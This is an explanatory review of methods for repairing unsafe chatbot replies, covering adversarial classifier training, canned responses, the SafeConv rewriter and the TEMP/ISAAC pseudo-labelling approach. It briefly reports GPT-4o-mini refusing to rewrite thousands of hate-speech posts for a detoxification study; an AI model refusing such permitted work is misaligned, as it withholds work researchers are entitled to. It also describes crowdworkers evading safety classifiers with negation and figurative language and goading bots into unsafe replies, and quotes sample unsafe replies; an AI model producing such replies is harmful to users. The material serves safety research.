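# Repairing unsafe chatbot replies with weak supervision and in-context examples

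## Unsafe chatbot replies and the ways to correct them

Chatbots learn to converse by imitating human conversations, including the insults and prejudices in them. An *unsafe reply* is one that, in its context, is offensive or biased, agrees with something harmful, or gives harmful advice. For example, "I think so" is usually harmless but is unsafe as a reply to a slur. Developers can reduce such replies by *supervised fine-tuning*, which further trains the chatbot's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on example conversations with the desired replies. People usually have to write those replies, which is expensive. Other methods use cheaper material, such as safe/unsafe labels, counts of how often replies occur, or a few examples in the prompt.

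*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) gives a mild example of an unsafe reply. A user told BlenderBot, a general-conversation chatbot from Facebook AI Research, that old people are gross and that making fun of them is a hobby. BlenderBot answered "Old people are gross, I agree" and then talked about playing with its dogs in the park.

The researchers' own remedy was a *canned response*, a fixed safe sentence, often a change of subject, that replaces any reply flagged as unsafe. Their corrected system asked "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggested the musician Gary Numan as a topic. A rewrite would keep as much of the bad reply as possible. For example, it might read, "I wouldn't call old people gross. My dogs and I meet plenty of them at the park."

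A developer could also put *safety demonstrations* in the prompt, before the user's remark. These are example conversations in which an unsafe remark gets a safe reply. After several of them, the chatbot might write "What makes you say that? A lot of older people would be hurt to hear it." This is *in-context learning*, a change in a model's behaviour that comes only from examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. A retrained chatbot could give the same reply without examples in its prompt if its training conversations contained replies of that sort. If they contained changes of subject instead, it will change the subject. For example, a version of BlenderBot that Xu and colleagues retrained on such conversations responded to "Women belong in the home" by offering to talk about Piccadilly Circus.

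The rewrite is a *repair*, which replaces an unsafe reply the chatbot has already written with a safe one that still fits the conversation. A canned response also replaces a finished reply, but it is a crude repair at best because it isn't tailored to the conversation. The demonstrations are a form of *steering*, which influences the chatbot before or while it writes so that its first reply is safer, and a developer can combine this with repair. Repair can save the useful parts of a faulty reply, but it adds a second step and risks damaging replies that were fine. Steering avoids the second step but offers no fallback if the first reply is still bad.

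### The supervised pipeline, 2019–2022

The usual approach in these years depended on a *safety classifier*, a model that labels a reply safe or unsafe. *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which developers train the classifier on conversations that people have labelled, use it to find unsafe replies, replace these with templates or human rewrites, and fine-tune the chatbot on the result.

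Every later step in correcting an unsafe reply depends on the classifier that detects it, and early classifiers were easy to fool. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to get offensive messages past a classifier that did well on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries at each point. They averaged 4.56 against the original classifier. The researchers then retrained it on 1,000 of the successful messages and had the workers attack again. By the third round of attack, the average had fallen to 1.6.

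When workers wrote offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier, 18% of the messages contained profanity. In the third adversarial round, only 1.2% did, because workers had turned to negation and to figures of speech like "snakes hiding in the grass". The final classifier, trained on these harder messages, reached an F1 score of 67.6 for the offensive class on the adversarial test messages, compared with 41.8 for a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages that are flagged, on a scale of 0 to 100.

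Dinan and colleagues then let workers write replies inside a conversation, and the average score against the best classifier so far rose back to 2.89. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" looks harmless on its own but is unsafe as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" On these replies, a classifier that was also given the earlier turns scored 66.4, compared with 59.0 for the same design given only the reply.

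All those messages came from people. Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to the chatbot's own output. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with various bots, tried to goad them into unsafe replies, and marked each reply as safe or not. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

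The researchers compared two uses for the classifiers. One was a two-stage system in which the classifier screens both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flags either one, the system gives a canned response. They tried a noncommittal response ("I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", followed by thanks for sharing) and a change of subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087.

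The other use was *baked-in* training. The classifier checks the training conversations, and wherever it flags the last message or the reply that follows, a canned response replaces the reply as the training target. The chatbot then trains on the altered data and runs without a classifier. Xu and colleagues wanted this because a separate filter takes extra computing power, and because anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter. They preferred replacing the flagged examples to deleting them, since a chatbot that has never seen abuse has not learned how to answer it and may repeat it.

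Human raters judged the systems' replies in 180 contexts from adversarial conversations. Other raters compared ordinary, friendly conversations and chose which bot they would rather talk to for a long time.

| System | Replies judged safe in adversarial contexts | Share preferring it to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Baked-in, change of subject, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 45% |
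| Baked-in, change of subject, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 46% |
| Two-stage, general safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Two-stage, classifier trained on BAD | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same plus a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% |

None of the preferences in the table differs significantly from an even split. When the researchers baked in the noncommittal response instead, raters significantly preferred plain BlenderBot, by 60 to 40. On safety, the separate classifier clearly beat baked-in training. The last two rows differ by only four replies out of 180, and the classifier trained on BAD had the advantage of training on conversations much like those in the test.

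I would not read the even preferences as evidence that users don't mind a change of subject.

In those friendly conversations, the system with the BAD classifier changed the subject in 0.3% of its replies and the fine-tuned baked-in model almost never did, so raters rarely saw the canned line. On rougher material from Reddit, the same baked-in model changed the subject 66.1% of the time, although an automatic classifier had flagged only 10.0% of plain BlenderBot's replies there. Part of that gap is by design, because an unsafe message from the user also calls for the canned response, but the model still abandons many conversations. The safety ratings have a related weakness, because raters judged whether a reply was offensive, and an offer to change the subject to something like Gary Numan rarely is.

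### Two complaints about the pipeline

Human labels cost money, and developers have to collect them again for each new kind of failure. Liang and colleagues criticize the whole pipeline for this, because hostile users adapt, as the crowdworkers of 2019 did within three rounds. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) argue that when a developer discovers, after release, a new class of inputs that draws unsafe replies, a safety filter needs new data and training to cover it. So does reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training on people's preferences that later became common for chatbots.

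The other complaint is that canned responses discard information and make conversations less interesting. *SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who plans to punch Bill for eating a donut. The chatbot calls the user a fool and adds that the matter is too trivial for a war. A canned response replaces the whole reply with a suggestion to talk about cats, whereas a rewrite changes "a fool" to "too impulsive" and keeps the good advice. When the chatbot is handling a booking, a canned response can discard more concrete information, because a rude reply may also contain the phone number the user asked for.

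Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) add in *ProsocialDialog* that evasion can shut down harmless conversations about race or gender, which excludes the people those conversations concern. But evasion can also be useful. In their review of earlier work, Xu and colleagues cite Chin and colleagues, who found that people enjoyed apologetic, emotionally aware answers to abuse more than evasive ones. They also cite Paranjape and colleagues, who found that avoidance combined with the user's name reduced repeat offences most.

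Templates cost almost nothing to write, and developers adopted them partly to avoid paying for human rewrites. Human rewrites fit the conversation better, but someone has to pay for them. The other methods are meant to produce replies that fit, for less money than a new human rewrite of every unsafe example.

### Datasets and detectors

Much of the testing uses DiaSafety, which Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built from Reddit conversations, existing datasets and chatbot output. It holds 11,492 pairs of a message and a reply, 6,311 safe and 5,181 unsafe. Their taxonomy has seven kinds of unsafe reply, and later work sometimes credits the dataset with all seven, but the data cover five:

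- offending the user, for instance by sarcasm or by cursing back;
- ignoring a risk to the user's health, as when a bot calls suicide "a pretty good option";
- giving medical advice without the qualifications for it;
- agreeing with a toxic remark;
- expressing a biased opinion about a gender, race or religion.

The other two are openly offensive language and opinions on sensitive topics. The researchers filtered out the openly offensive replies so that every unsafe reply in DiaSafety looks acceptable until one reads the message before it. This makes the dataset a hard test for repair, because there is often no bad word to remove. However, the context is always a single message. An automatic procedure labelled about half of the pairs, those on medical advice and toxic agreement, and it matched human judgement 92% to 93% of the time in a check.

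ProsocialDialog supplies the good replies that DiaSafety lacks. Kim and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 play a speaker with harmful plans or opinions, partly to spare people from writing them, while crowdworkers wrote the answers. The workers based each answer on a "rule of thumb" such as "You should look out for others", and the guidelines favoured asking questions first, showing empathy and suggesting something better. The 58,137 conversations also carry safety labels, including one for emergencies that need a human to step in.

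*SaFeRDialogues* (2021), by Ung and colleagues, deals with recovery rather than repair, since the user has already read the unsafe remark. It extends dialogues from BAD with a message that objects to the remark and a reply that accepts the objection gracefully. Chatbots fine-tuned on these dialogues and ordinary chat learned to apologise when challenged without apologising all the time, and raters still found them engaging.

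Researchers repeatedly use four detectors, both as filters and to score experiments. Detoxify is an open-source classifier trained on large collections of toxic and biased text. Perspective API is a free online service that returns a probability that a text is toxic. Both score each message on its own. The BBF classifier, from the build-break-fix work of Dinan and colleagues, and the BAD classifier of Xu and colleagues also use the preceding turns. All four did poorly on DiaSafety, though the BAD classifier did better than the others.

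### What "without full retraining" can mean

Ways to correct unsafe chatbot replies differ a good deal in the resources they need. In the least demanding, the developer edits only the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Meade and colleagues do this by adding safety demonstrations, which they retrieve from ProsocialDialog by similarity to the current conversation. A prompt can also repair a reply by telling the model to criticise what it wrote and write a better version.

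A developer can instead leave the chatbot alone and train a *corrector*, a separate model that takes the chatbot's reply and outputs a corrected version. This works even if the developer can't access the chatbot's weights. Another option is to add a small set of new weights to the chatbot, called an adapter, and train only those. Removing the adapter restores the original chatbot. The developer can also tune the chatbot itself on replies that an algorithm has chosen, which avoids the work of writing replies but saves little on training.

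The training signal matters as much as the weights. *Weak supervision* means training on easily obtained but noisy signals, such as safe/unsafe labels, scores or frequencies, instead of safe replies written by people. A *pseudo-label* is a training target chosen by an algorithm. Liang and colleagues use pseudo-labels in their system TEMP, which picks common replies from similar conversations on the assumption that unsafe replies are rare. Baked-in training took a similar approach in 2020, but always used the same few templates as targets.

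| Method | What the developer trains | Signal | Steers or repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety demonstrations (Meade and colleagues) | Nothing | Human-written safe replies, placed in the prompt | Steers |
| Prompted self-criticism | Nothing | Written instructions and the model's own judgement | Repairs |
| TEMP (Liang and colleagues) | A small separate rewriter | Frequency of replies; safety labels in one variant | Repairs |
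| SafeConv rewriter (Zhang and colleagues) | A small separate rewriter | Human-written safe replies | Repairs |
| Baked-in training (Xu and colleagues) | The chatbot | A classifier's flags plus a template | Steers |

A method that needs little of one resource may need a lot of another. Safety demonstrations require no training, but Meade and colleagues draw them from about 42,000 conversations for which crowdworkers wrote the safe replies. TEMP in its basic form needs no human-written safe replies or safety labels, but it requires training a rewriter, and its targets are only as safe as the common replies in the data.

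## SafeConv: a rewriter trained on human-written safe replies

The most direct way to train a corrector is to pay people to write a safe version of each unsafe reply and then train a model on the pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this for Chinese in SafeConv. Their results provide a baseline for cheaper methods, and they also reported the cost of the human work.

### The data

SafeConv holds 160,000 short dialogues from Weibo, a Chinese social network, each with a context (the conversation so far) and a reply. Of these, 60,000 come from LCCC, a corpus whose makers had removed dialogues with toxic words or sensitive topics. The other 100,000 come from Pchatbot, which was filtered less heavily. Annotators found 26,847 unsafe replies, 12.5% of the LCCC replies and 19.3% of the Pchatbot ones. The unsafe replies in LCCC tend to be subtler because the filters had already removed the obvious ones.

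Annotators labelled the context and the reply as safe or unsafe, marked the words that made a reply unsafe (its *unsafe spans*), and wrote a safe alternative. Some spans are offensive in any context, such as "stupid" said to a user who has lost a wallet. Others are unsafe only in context, and these usually cover a whole clause. For example, "Cockroaches are good" is an unsafe reply to a user who asks for something delicious to eat, though no single word makes it unsafe. The safe alternative had to fit the conversation and keep it going, so the guidelines discouraged replies like "Ok".

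Human-written alternatives can still be evasive. Zhang and colleagues count replies on sensitive topics as unsafe. In one of their examples, a user asks whether China's COVID-19 controls are excessive, and the chatbot agrees that they are. In the safe alternative, it claims to have no opinion and suggests changing the subject, much like a canned response. A rewriter trained on such pairs will learn to dodge political questions.

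Three people annotated each dialogue independently. Their average pairwise Cohen's kappa on the safety labels was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers treated a reply as unsafe if any of the three marked it, and they kept all the alternatives. This rule catches subtle cases, but it can also label a reply unsafe because of one person's mistake or unusual sensitivity. For example, annotators may disagree about a rare Chinese word that translates roughly as "shitizen", which can be an insult or a joke at one's own expense.

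To choose a contractor, the researchers had five candidates label the same 100 dialogues and hired the one whose labels best matched their own. The contractor supplied seven annotators and a quality specialist, who delivered 16 batches of 10,000 dialogues. One of the researchers checked 100 random dialogues from each batch and kept sending the batch back until no more than 5% of those checked contained an error. This was a reasonable check on the labels but a limited one on the rewrites, because only about 17 of every 100 dialogues had an unsafe reply to rewrite.

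### Checker, tagger and rewriter

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 80% of the data and kept 10% for testing. The *checker*, a safety classifier built on the pretrained language model RoBERTa, reads the context and the reply together. Its F1 score for unsafe replies was 74.6. On the same test, a checker trained on COLD, a dataset of offensive Chinese, scored 32.3, a commercial one from Baidu scored 46.4, and random guessing scored 25.8. The SafeConv checker had an advantage because its training dialogues came from the same sources as the test dialogues.

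The human score on this task was 81.3, the average for a single annotator compared with the merged labels. This comparison is biased in favour of the humans, because each annotator's own votes helped to decide the merged labels. The reported human precision (the share of flagged replies that are unsafe) is also hard to explain. If one vote is enough to make a reply unsafe, no annotator can raise a false alarm, so precision should be 100%, but it is reported as 85.3%. The seven-point gap between checker and human is therefore only a rough guide. The checker's recall, the share of unsafe replies that it catches, is more useful for judging repair, because a rewriter can't fix a reply that the checker has let through. The checker missed 28% of unsafe replies overall and 41% in the subtler LCCC dialogues.

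The *tagger* has the same design, but it labels each word as the beginning of an unsafe span, the inside of one, or neither. It recovers the annotators' spans with an F1 of 56.3, compared with 76 for single annotators. To see whether the tagged words explained the checker's decisions, the researchers hid them in 1,988 replies that the checker had flagged. The checker then passed 85.8% of the replies, compared with 96.7% when the researchers hid the words that annotators had marked. So even a mediocre tagger usually finds the words that made the checker flag a reply, though the researchers didn't test what happens when random words are hidden.

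Later work marks more than the offending words, because the same phrase can be harmful in one message and harmless in another. In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of "selling personal information", which a message might condemn or solicit. Their detector scores every word for 32 kinds of cue, including quotation and rejection, and uses the scores to judge the harm's type and severity.

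SafeConv's *rewriter* repairs unsafe replies. It is a version of BART, a pretrained model that takes one text as input and generates another. The rewriter takes the context and the unsafe reply and generates a safe alternative word by word, which Zhang and colleagues call contextual rewriting. It does not receive the tagger's spans, so it has to determine what to change from the context and the reply alone.

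The rewriter's BLEU score was 63.0, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. The score is weak evidence of safety. If the annotator changed one word of a long reply, a model that copied the unsafe original would still share most of its words with the reference. Zhang and colleagues did not report the BLEU score for copying the original, so it is hard to tell how much of the 63.0 reflects learned repair.

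### The rewriter attached to existing chatbots

A better test is whether the checker and rewriter make a real chatbot safer. Zhang and colleagues tried them on four open-source Chinese chatbots, two versions of CDialGPT (95.5 million parameters each) and two of EVA (300 million and 970 million). They took human conversations in which a classifier had flagged the reply as unsafe, removed those replies, and gave the remaining 14,632 contexts to the chatbots. When the checker flagged a chatbot's reply, the rewriter replaced it, and the checker then judged the new version. The counts below are averages over four runs.

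| Chatbot | Flagged replies before rewriting | After rewriting | After further training of the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDialGPT-base | 484.0 | 174.5 | 85.0 |
| CDialGPT-large | 439.8 | 176.0 | 89.0 |
| EVA-base | 445.0 | 156.3 | 75.5 |
| EVA-large | 502.8 | 160.5 | 71.5 |

The basic rewriter removed 60% to 68% of the flagged replies, reducing their share of all replies from a little over 3% to a little over 1%. Further training used reinforcement learning on 1,284 examples the rewriter had failed to fix, with the checker's score as the reward. This took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor and needed no new human labels. After it, the rewriter removed about half of the flagged replies that had remained.

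These percentages leave out every unsafe reply that the checker missed. If it caught 72% of the chatbots' unsafe replies, as it did on the test set, a 64% cut in flagged replies would be only a 46% cut in unsafe ones. The further training can also reward the rewriter for unsafe replies that the checker misses, and the final score would count those replies as safe because it comes from the same checker.

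Human judgements offer some protection against this. Five people rated the original replies as unsafe in 92.6% of cases, the rewrites in 36.5%, and the rewrites after further training in 9.7%. Zhang and colleagues report relative reductions of 56.1% and 82.9%, but those figures are percentage-point differences. The relative reductions are about 61% and 90%.

It is less clear which replies these people judged. For the quality ratings, the researchers drew 100 cases at random from those the rewriter had successfully converted to safe ones. If the safety labels cover the same cases, more than a third of the rewrites that had passed the checker were still unsafe. If they cover a broader sample, the 36.5% is consistent with the 32% to 40% of rewrites that the checker rejected. Zhang and colleagues take the match as a sign that the checker is trustworthy, which makes sense only if the labels cover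 the broader sample.

Raters saw little change in quality. On a five-point scale, fluency went from 3.27 to 3.25, coherence with the context from 2.27 to 2.29, and informativeness from 2.85 to 2.75. Informativeness fell slightly because the rewriter sometimes deleted unsafe content without replacing it. But the chatbots' original replies were barely coherent, so they had little quality to lose. A rewriter of this size might well damage the longer and better replies of a current chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also did not test canned responses in the same experiment, so their case that rewriting makes for better conversation rests on examples and these ratings.

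The experiment shows that the rewriter needs the context. A version trained without it left 21% to 59% more flagged replies, depending on the chatbot.

The rewriter commonly failed in two ways. Sometimes it copied the unsafe reply unchanged, which Zhang and colleagues trace to training pairs in which the safe and unsafe versions are nearly identical. Other times it removed only part of the problem. For example, it changed "He is such a stupid person", about someone who had lost his wallet again, to "He is such a person", which is still an insult. Zhang and colleagues attribute this second failure to faulty annotations.

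### What the human labels cost

*Exploring Intrinsic Alignments within Text Corpus*, by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), repeats, for large language models, Liang and colleagues' complaint about the cost and upkeep of human labels. SafeConv's annotation, for example, cost 57,600 RMB (about $8,000 at seven yuan to the dollar) and took a month. That is 0.36 RMB per dialogue for three sets of labels, spans and any rewrites, or about 2.15 RMB (30 cents) per unsafe reply found. Zhang and colleagues have released the data for research, so others can train a rewriter without paying for the labels again.

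At these prices, cost is a weak reason for a company to avoid human-written replies to common insults in Chinese, but few projects could count on the same prices. Each worker earned 7,200 RMB for the month, well above the city's average wage of 4,103 RMB but only about $6 an hour in a 176-hour working month. The seven workers were also very fast, producing 480,000 annotations at a rate of about one every nine seconds, including the time spent writing alternatives. That pace may have contributed to the faulty annotations.

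*Distill or Annotate?* (2023) prices tweet labelling at $15 an hour, with annotators labelling 82 tweets an hour. At those rates, three labels for each of SafeConv's 160,000 dialogues would cost about $88,000, excluding the cost of writing safe replies. The tasks differ, but speed accounts for more of the cost gap than pay does.

Pay depends on where the annotators live as well as on the language. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, hired native speakers in Germany to rewrite vulgar Chinese sentences at €20 an hour, while their Amharic annotators in Ethiopia earned $5.80. They got 1,000 usable rewrites from 1,380 Chinese sentences but only 1,103 from 3,521 German ones, because many sentences had no acceptable non-toxic version. A developer can't avoid this expense by translating SafeConv, since Zhang and colleagues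 warn that differences in syntax and culture would make some labels wrong.

New kinds of failure are a bigger problem for the supervised approach, and SafeConv's low price per unsafe reply may not apply to them. The price was low because one reply in six was unsafe. At the same 0.36 RMB per dialogue, each unsafe reply would cost 12 RMB if 3% of replies were unsafe, as in the chatbot experiment, and 360 RMB if one in a thousand were. A developer can screen dialogues with a classifier before paying anyone to read them, but a classifier trained on known failures may miss new ones. Zhang and colleagues did screen their dialogues, with a classifier that was 88% accurate on translated online comments, and annotators still judged five in six of the replies safe. Some failures would also need more expensive annotators, because a person hired to spot insults may not recognise a dangerous drug dose.

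Language models have since made written replacements much cheaper, which also weakens the cost argument. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) reports that a crowdworker's paraphrase cost about 5 cents and ChatGPT's roughly 1/600 of that, though the paraphrases were of ordinary requests, not unsafe replies. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, trained BART on toxic comments paired with rewrites by either people or GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. A classifier labeled 98% of the outputs non-toxic with machine-written training data and 96% with human-written data. The machine-written data also gave more fluent outputs, but they kept less of the original meaning, with a similarity score of 0.70 compared with 0.85. When Yuan and colleagues turned to hate speech, GPT-4o-mini at first refused to rewrite 4,103 of 11,905 posts,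 and a second prompt produced rewrites for only 474 of those.

A developer can also have a model draft the rewrites and pay people to correct them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for Chinese social media posts and dialogues in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, using drafts from the language model Qwen-Max. Annotators set aside most of the 5,132 drafts because the original text was too toxic to rewrite or not toxic at all. Of the rest, they accepted 482 as written and edited 1,085.

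## TEMP and ISAAC: choosing safe replies by clustering the training data

TEMP and its successor ISAAC replace unsafe replies with replies from conversations the developer already has. Suppose a hundred people in the training data answered some version of "I failed my exam again". If most were kind and a few were cruel in different ways, a reply that resembles many of the others is probably safe.

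Liang and colleagues built TEMP on this idea in 2023 and revised it in 2025 as ISAAC (Intrinsically Supervised Alignments by Assessing Corpus). Both rest on a *majority assumption* that, for a given kind of message, unsafe replies are few and unlike one another.

The 2025 paper calls ISAAC a coarse first step that complements training on human feedback. *TEMP* (Liang, 2026), a short web note by the lead researcher, makes the stronger claim that a good sampling strategy can align a model with human values without reinforcement learning.

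### From conversations to pseudo-labels

The algorithm starts with pairs of a message and a reply, and it has no safety labels. For each pair, it goes through these steps:

1. It finds similar messages. A pretrained language model turns each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The algorithm then gathers the replies to the nearest messages.
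2. It clusters those replies by their own embeddings, so that replies with similar meanings end up together.
3. It divides the size of each cluster by the total number of replies, which gives the cluster's fraction.
4. It turns the fractions into probabilities that favour large clusters, and draws a cluster.
5. It takes a reply from that cluster as the pseudo-label for the original pair.

The algorithm is simpler for booking systems, because their data already record what each reply does, such as giving a phone number or asking about price. It groups replies by function and puts only identical replies in the same cluster. Placeholders like "[phone]" replace the details, so two replies with different phone numbers can count as identical.

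In ordinary chat, the clusters come from DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups texts with enough neighbours within a set distance and leaves isolated texts unclustered. If unsafe replies really are unlike one another, many of them should be isolated. Discarding isolated texts would then make the pseudo-labels safer before any sampling, but pooling them into one leftover cluster could make that cluster the largest. Liang and colleagues do not specify which they did. The distance matters too, because a large one merges replies that have little in common. Embeddings can also place a sentence near its negation, so "you are useless" and "you aren't useless" might share a cluster.

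For step 4, Liang and colleagues use two rules. The *maximum* rule, or "winner takes all", always draws from the largest cluster. This limits variety, since every message of a given kind gets a target from the same cluster. The *softmax* rule gives smaller clusters a chance. It makes the probability of each cluster proportional to

exp(d / (SI × τ))

where d is the cluster's fraction, τ is a *temperature* that the developer sets, and SI is a *sensitive indicator* that the algorithm computes from the cluster sizes:

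SI = (N₁ − N₂) / max(N₁ − N_last, ε)

Here N₁, N₂ and N_last are the sizes of the largest, second-largest and smallest clusters. The constant ε is 0.001 and prevents division by zero when all the clusters are the same size. A lower τ or a lower SI concentrates the probability on the largest cluster.

To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose the hundred replies about the failed exam form four clusters. Fifty ask kindly what happened, 20 explain how to retake the exam, 15 call the user stupid, and 15 recommend cheating. The last two clusters are unsafe. SI is (50 − 20) / (50 − 15), or 0.857.

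| Rule | Kind question (50) | Retake advice (20) | Insult (15) | Cheating advice (15) | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Maximum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 94% | 3% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 33% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 44% |

In this example, the softmax does worse at temperature 1 than picking a reply at random, and it does better only at temperatures below about 0.33. The exponential function gives even a tiny cluster a weight of at least 1, and at high temperatures all the weights are close to 1. The rule then chooses each cluster with nearly equal probability, and half of the clusters are unsafe.

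ISAAC has a further safeguard that the preprint's algorithm lacks. Before it applies the softmax, it keeps only the k largest clusters, and then only as many of those as it needs to reach a total fraction p. With k set to 2, both unsafe clusters in the exam example would drop out and the temperature would no longer affect safety. But Liang and colleagues don't report k, p or the temperature.

Without those settings, it is hard to know how often the algorithm drew from unsafe clusters. The notation makes this harder, because ISAAC's pseudocode applies the softmax to fractions, while the equations in both papers apply it to the cluster sizes themselves. In the exam example, a temperature of 1 applied to sizes is equivalent to 0.01 applied to fractions, and at that setting the algorithm would almost never draw an unsafe reply.

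### When to sharpen

SI lies between 0 and 1. It is near 0 when the two largest clusters are almost the same size, and near 1 when the largest is much bigger than the others. Since SI divides the exponent, the softmax is sharpest when the largest clusters are close in size. The 2025 paper explains that if one cluster already holds most of the replies, the algorithm will probably draw from it anyway, which leaves room for some variety. If the largest clusters are close in size, more sharpening is needed to make a safe draw likely.

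The preprint gives the opposite explanation, that the softmax should sharpen strongly when the largest cluster holds most of the replies and relax when that cluster is similar in size to the others. But its formula has N₁ − N₂ in both the numerator and the denominator, so SI is 1 whenever the largest cluster is bigger than the runner-up, and the softmax is unaffected. The revised formula matches the revised explanation, so the preprint's version looks like a mistake that Liang and colleagues later corrected. In both versions, SI is 0 when the two largest clusters tie, which makes the softmax divide by zero, so either formula needs an added rule for ties.

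The revised indicator matters mainly when the largest clusters are close in size. In the exam example, it lowers the unsafe share from 5% to 3% at temperature 0.1 and has almost no effect at temperature 1. If the two safe clusters instead held 36 and 34 replies, and the unsafe ones still held 15 each, SI would fall to 0.095 and the unsafe share at temperature 1 would be 11%. This sharpening helps if the two largest clusters are both safe. If one of them is unsafe, sharpening also raises that cluster's probability and lowers that of the smaller safe clusters.

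### Training on the chosen replies

TEMP trains a corrector, called a rephraser, to turn each original reply into its pseudo-label. The rephraser is built on T5-small, a small pretrained model of the same type as SafeConv's BART. ISAAC can also train a T5 rephraser, to repair the output of closed models such as GPT-4. Alternatively, a developer can fine-tune the language model itself to answer each message with the corresponding pseudo-label, which is steering because it changes the first reply.

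In the preprint's equations, the rephraser receives only the reply, not the message before it. SafeConv's rewriter did much worse without that message. The 2025 paper describes a rephraser that works "under a given context", and its equation for training on several targets includes both the message and the reply.

TEMP's training pairs also differ from SafeConv's. A SafeConv annotator read one unsafe reply and often changed only a few words. TEMP pairs a reply with another person's reply to a similar message, and the two may have nothing in common. The rephraser therefore learns to substitute a typical reply more than to edit the original, and it may remove good advice along with the insult. This is less of a problem for booking systems, where replies in the same group convey the same kind of information.

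Safe replies get pseudo-labels too, because the algorithm can't tell which replies are unsafe. In the exam example, a reply explaining how to retake the exam would usually get "what happened?" as its target. Training on such pairs doesn't teach a rephraser to leave good replies unchanged, so a developer who wants to preserve them would still need a classifier to decide which replies to rephrase.

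Liang and colleagues add two refinements to the training. In *multi-target training*, the algorithm draws several pseudo-labels for each pair and averages the training loss over them, so no single draw determines what the model learns. If it draws five and each has a 3% chance of being unsafe, as in the exam example at temperature 0.1, unsafe targets will outnumber safe ones in about 0.03% of cases. At temperature 1, where each has a 44% chance of being unsafe, they will do so in 39% of cases. More targets therefore help only if the sampling is already fairly safe.

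The stated aim of multi-target training is a general reply that need not match any of the targets. This gives up some detail for safety. Training a model on five different answers to the same message encourages wording that would suit all of them, and the result may be nearly as bland as a canned response.

*Tempering training* divides the training into stages and draws new pseudo-labels at each one, so the model sees different answers to the same message and is less likely to memorise any of them. In the preprint, each stage also multiplies the temperature by a fixed ratio. If the temperature halved from 0.4 to 0.2 and then 0.1, the unsafe share in the exam example would fall from 34% to 18% and then 3%. With a ratio above 1, the labels would get worse at each stage. The 2025 paper keeps the stages and the new draws but does not mention a changing temperature.

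### The theorem about convex sampling

Liang and colleagues support their sampling rules with two theorems. One, which is correct, is that random sampling leaves the unsafe share of the data unchanged. If 30% of the replies in a group are unsafe, random replacement turns 21% of the group's replies from unsafe to safe (30% × 70%) and another 21% from safe to unsafe, so the changes cancel out. The algorithm therefore has to favour some clusters over others.

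The other theorem is about how to favour them. The safe clusters *dominate* if there are at least as many of them as unsafe clusters and, when each group is ranked by size, every unsafe cluster is smaller than the safe cluster of the same rank. A sampling rule is *convex* if each additional unit of cluster size adds more weight than the last. According to the theorem, when the safe clusters dominate, any convex rule makes the unsafe share of the pseudo-labels lower than the unsafe share of the data.

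The exam example contradicts the theorem. The safe clusters dominate, since 50 and 20 are both larger than 15, and the exponential function is convex at every temperature. But the softmax at temperature 1 raises the unsafe share from 30% to 44%. The theorem still fails if the weights are scaled to add up to 1, because a softmax probability below one half is a convex function of the cluster's fraction when SI and the other clusters are held fixed. All four probabilities here are below one half.

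The proof in the preprint's Appendix C adds a condition that would exclude this case. Under this condition, the slope of the sampling rule is zero or positive for safe clusters and zero or negative for unsafe ones. The theorem doesn't include the condition. The proof bases it on the fractions adding up to 1, but it doesn't follow from that, because softmax probabilities also add up to 1 and their slope is positive for every cluster at every temperature.

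The condition is therefore too strict. It rules out the softmax at temperature 1, where it fails, but also at temperature 0.1, where it works well. The proof doesn't cover the softmax at any temperature. It also doesn't cover the maximum rule, because that rule has no slope where it jumps from 0 to 1. The maximum rule doesn't need the theorem, since dominance already guarantees that the largest cluster is safe. The theorem appears in the 2025 paper without a proof or the extra condition.

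Squaring the fractions, a different convex rule, would not save the theorem. It gives almost no weight to tiny clusters, which cuts the unsafe share in the exam example from 30% to 13%. But it can raise the unsafe share even when the safe clusters dominate. Suppose the safe clusters hold 40 and 20 replies and the unsafe ones hold 39 and 1. Squaring then raises the unsafe share from 40% to 43%, because it increases the weight of the unsafe cluster of 39 relative to the safe cluster of 20.

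The theorem needs stronger conditions to be correct. It would hold if every safe cluster were larger than every unsafe one and the rule gave larger clusters more weight *per reply*. Squaring always meets the condition on weights, but the softmax meets it only when the temperature is low enough for the cluster sizes involved.

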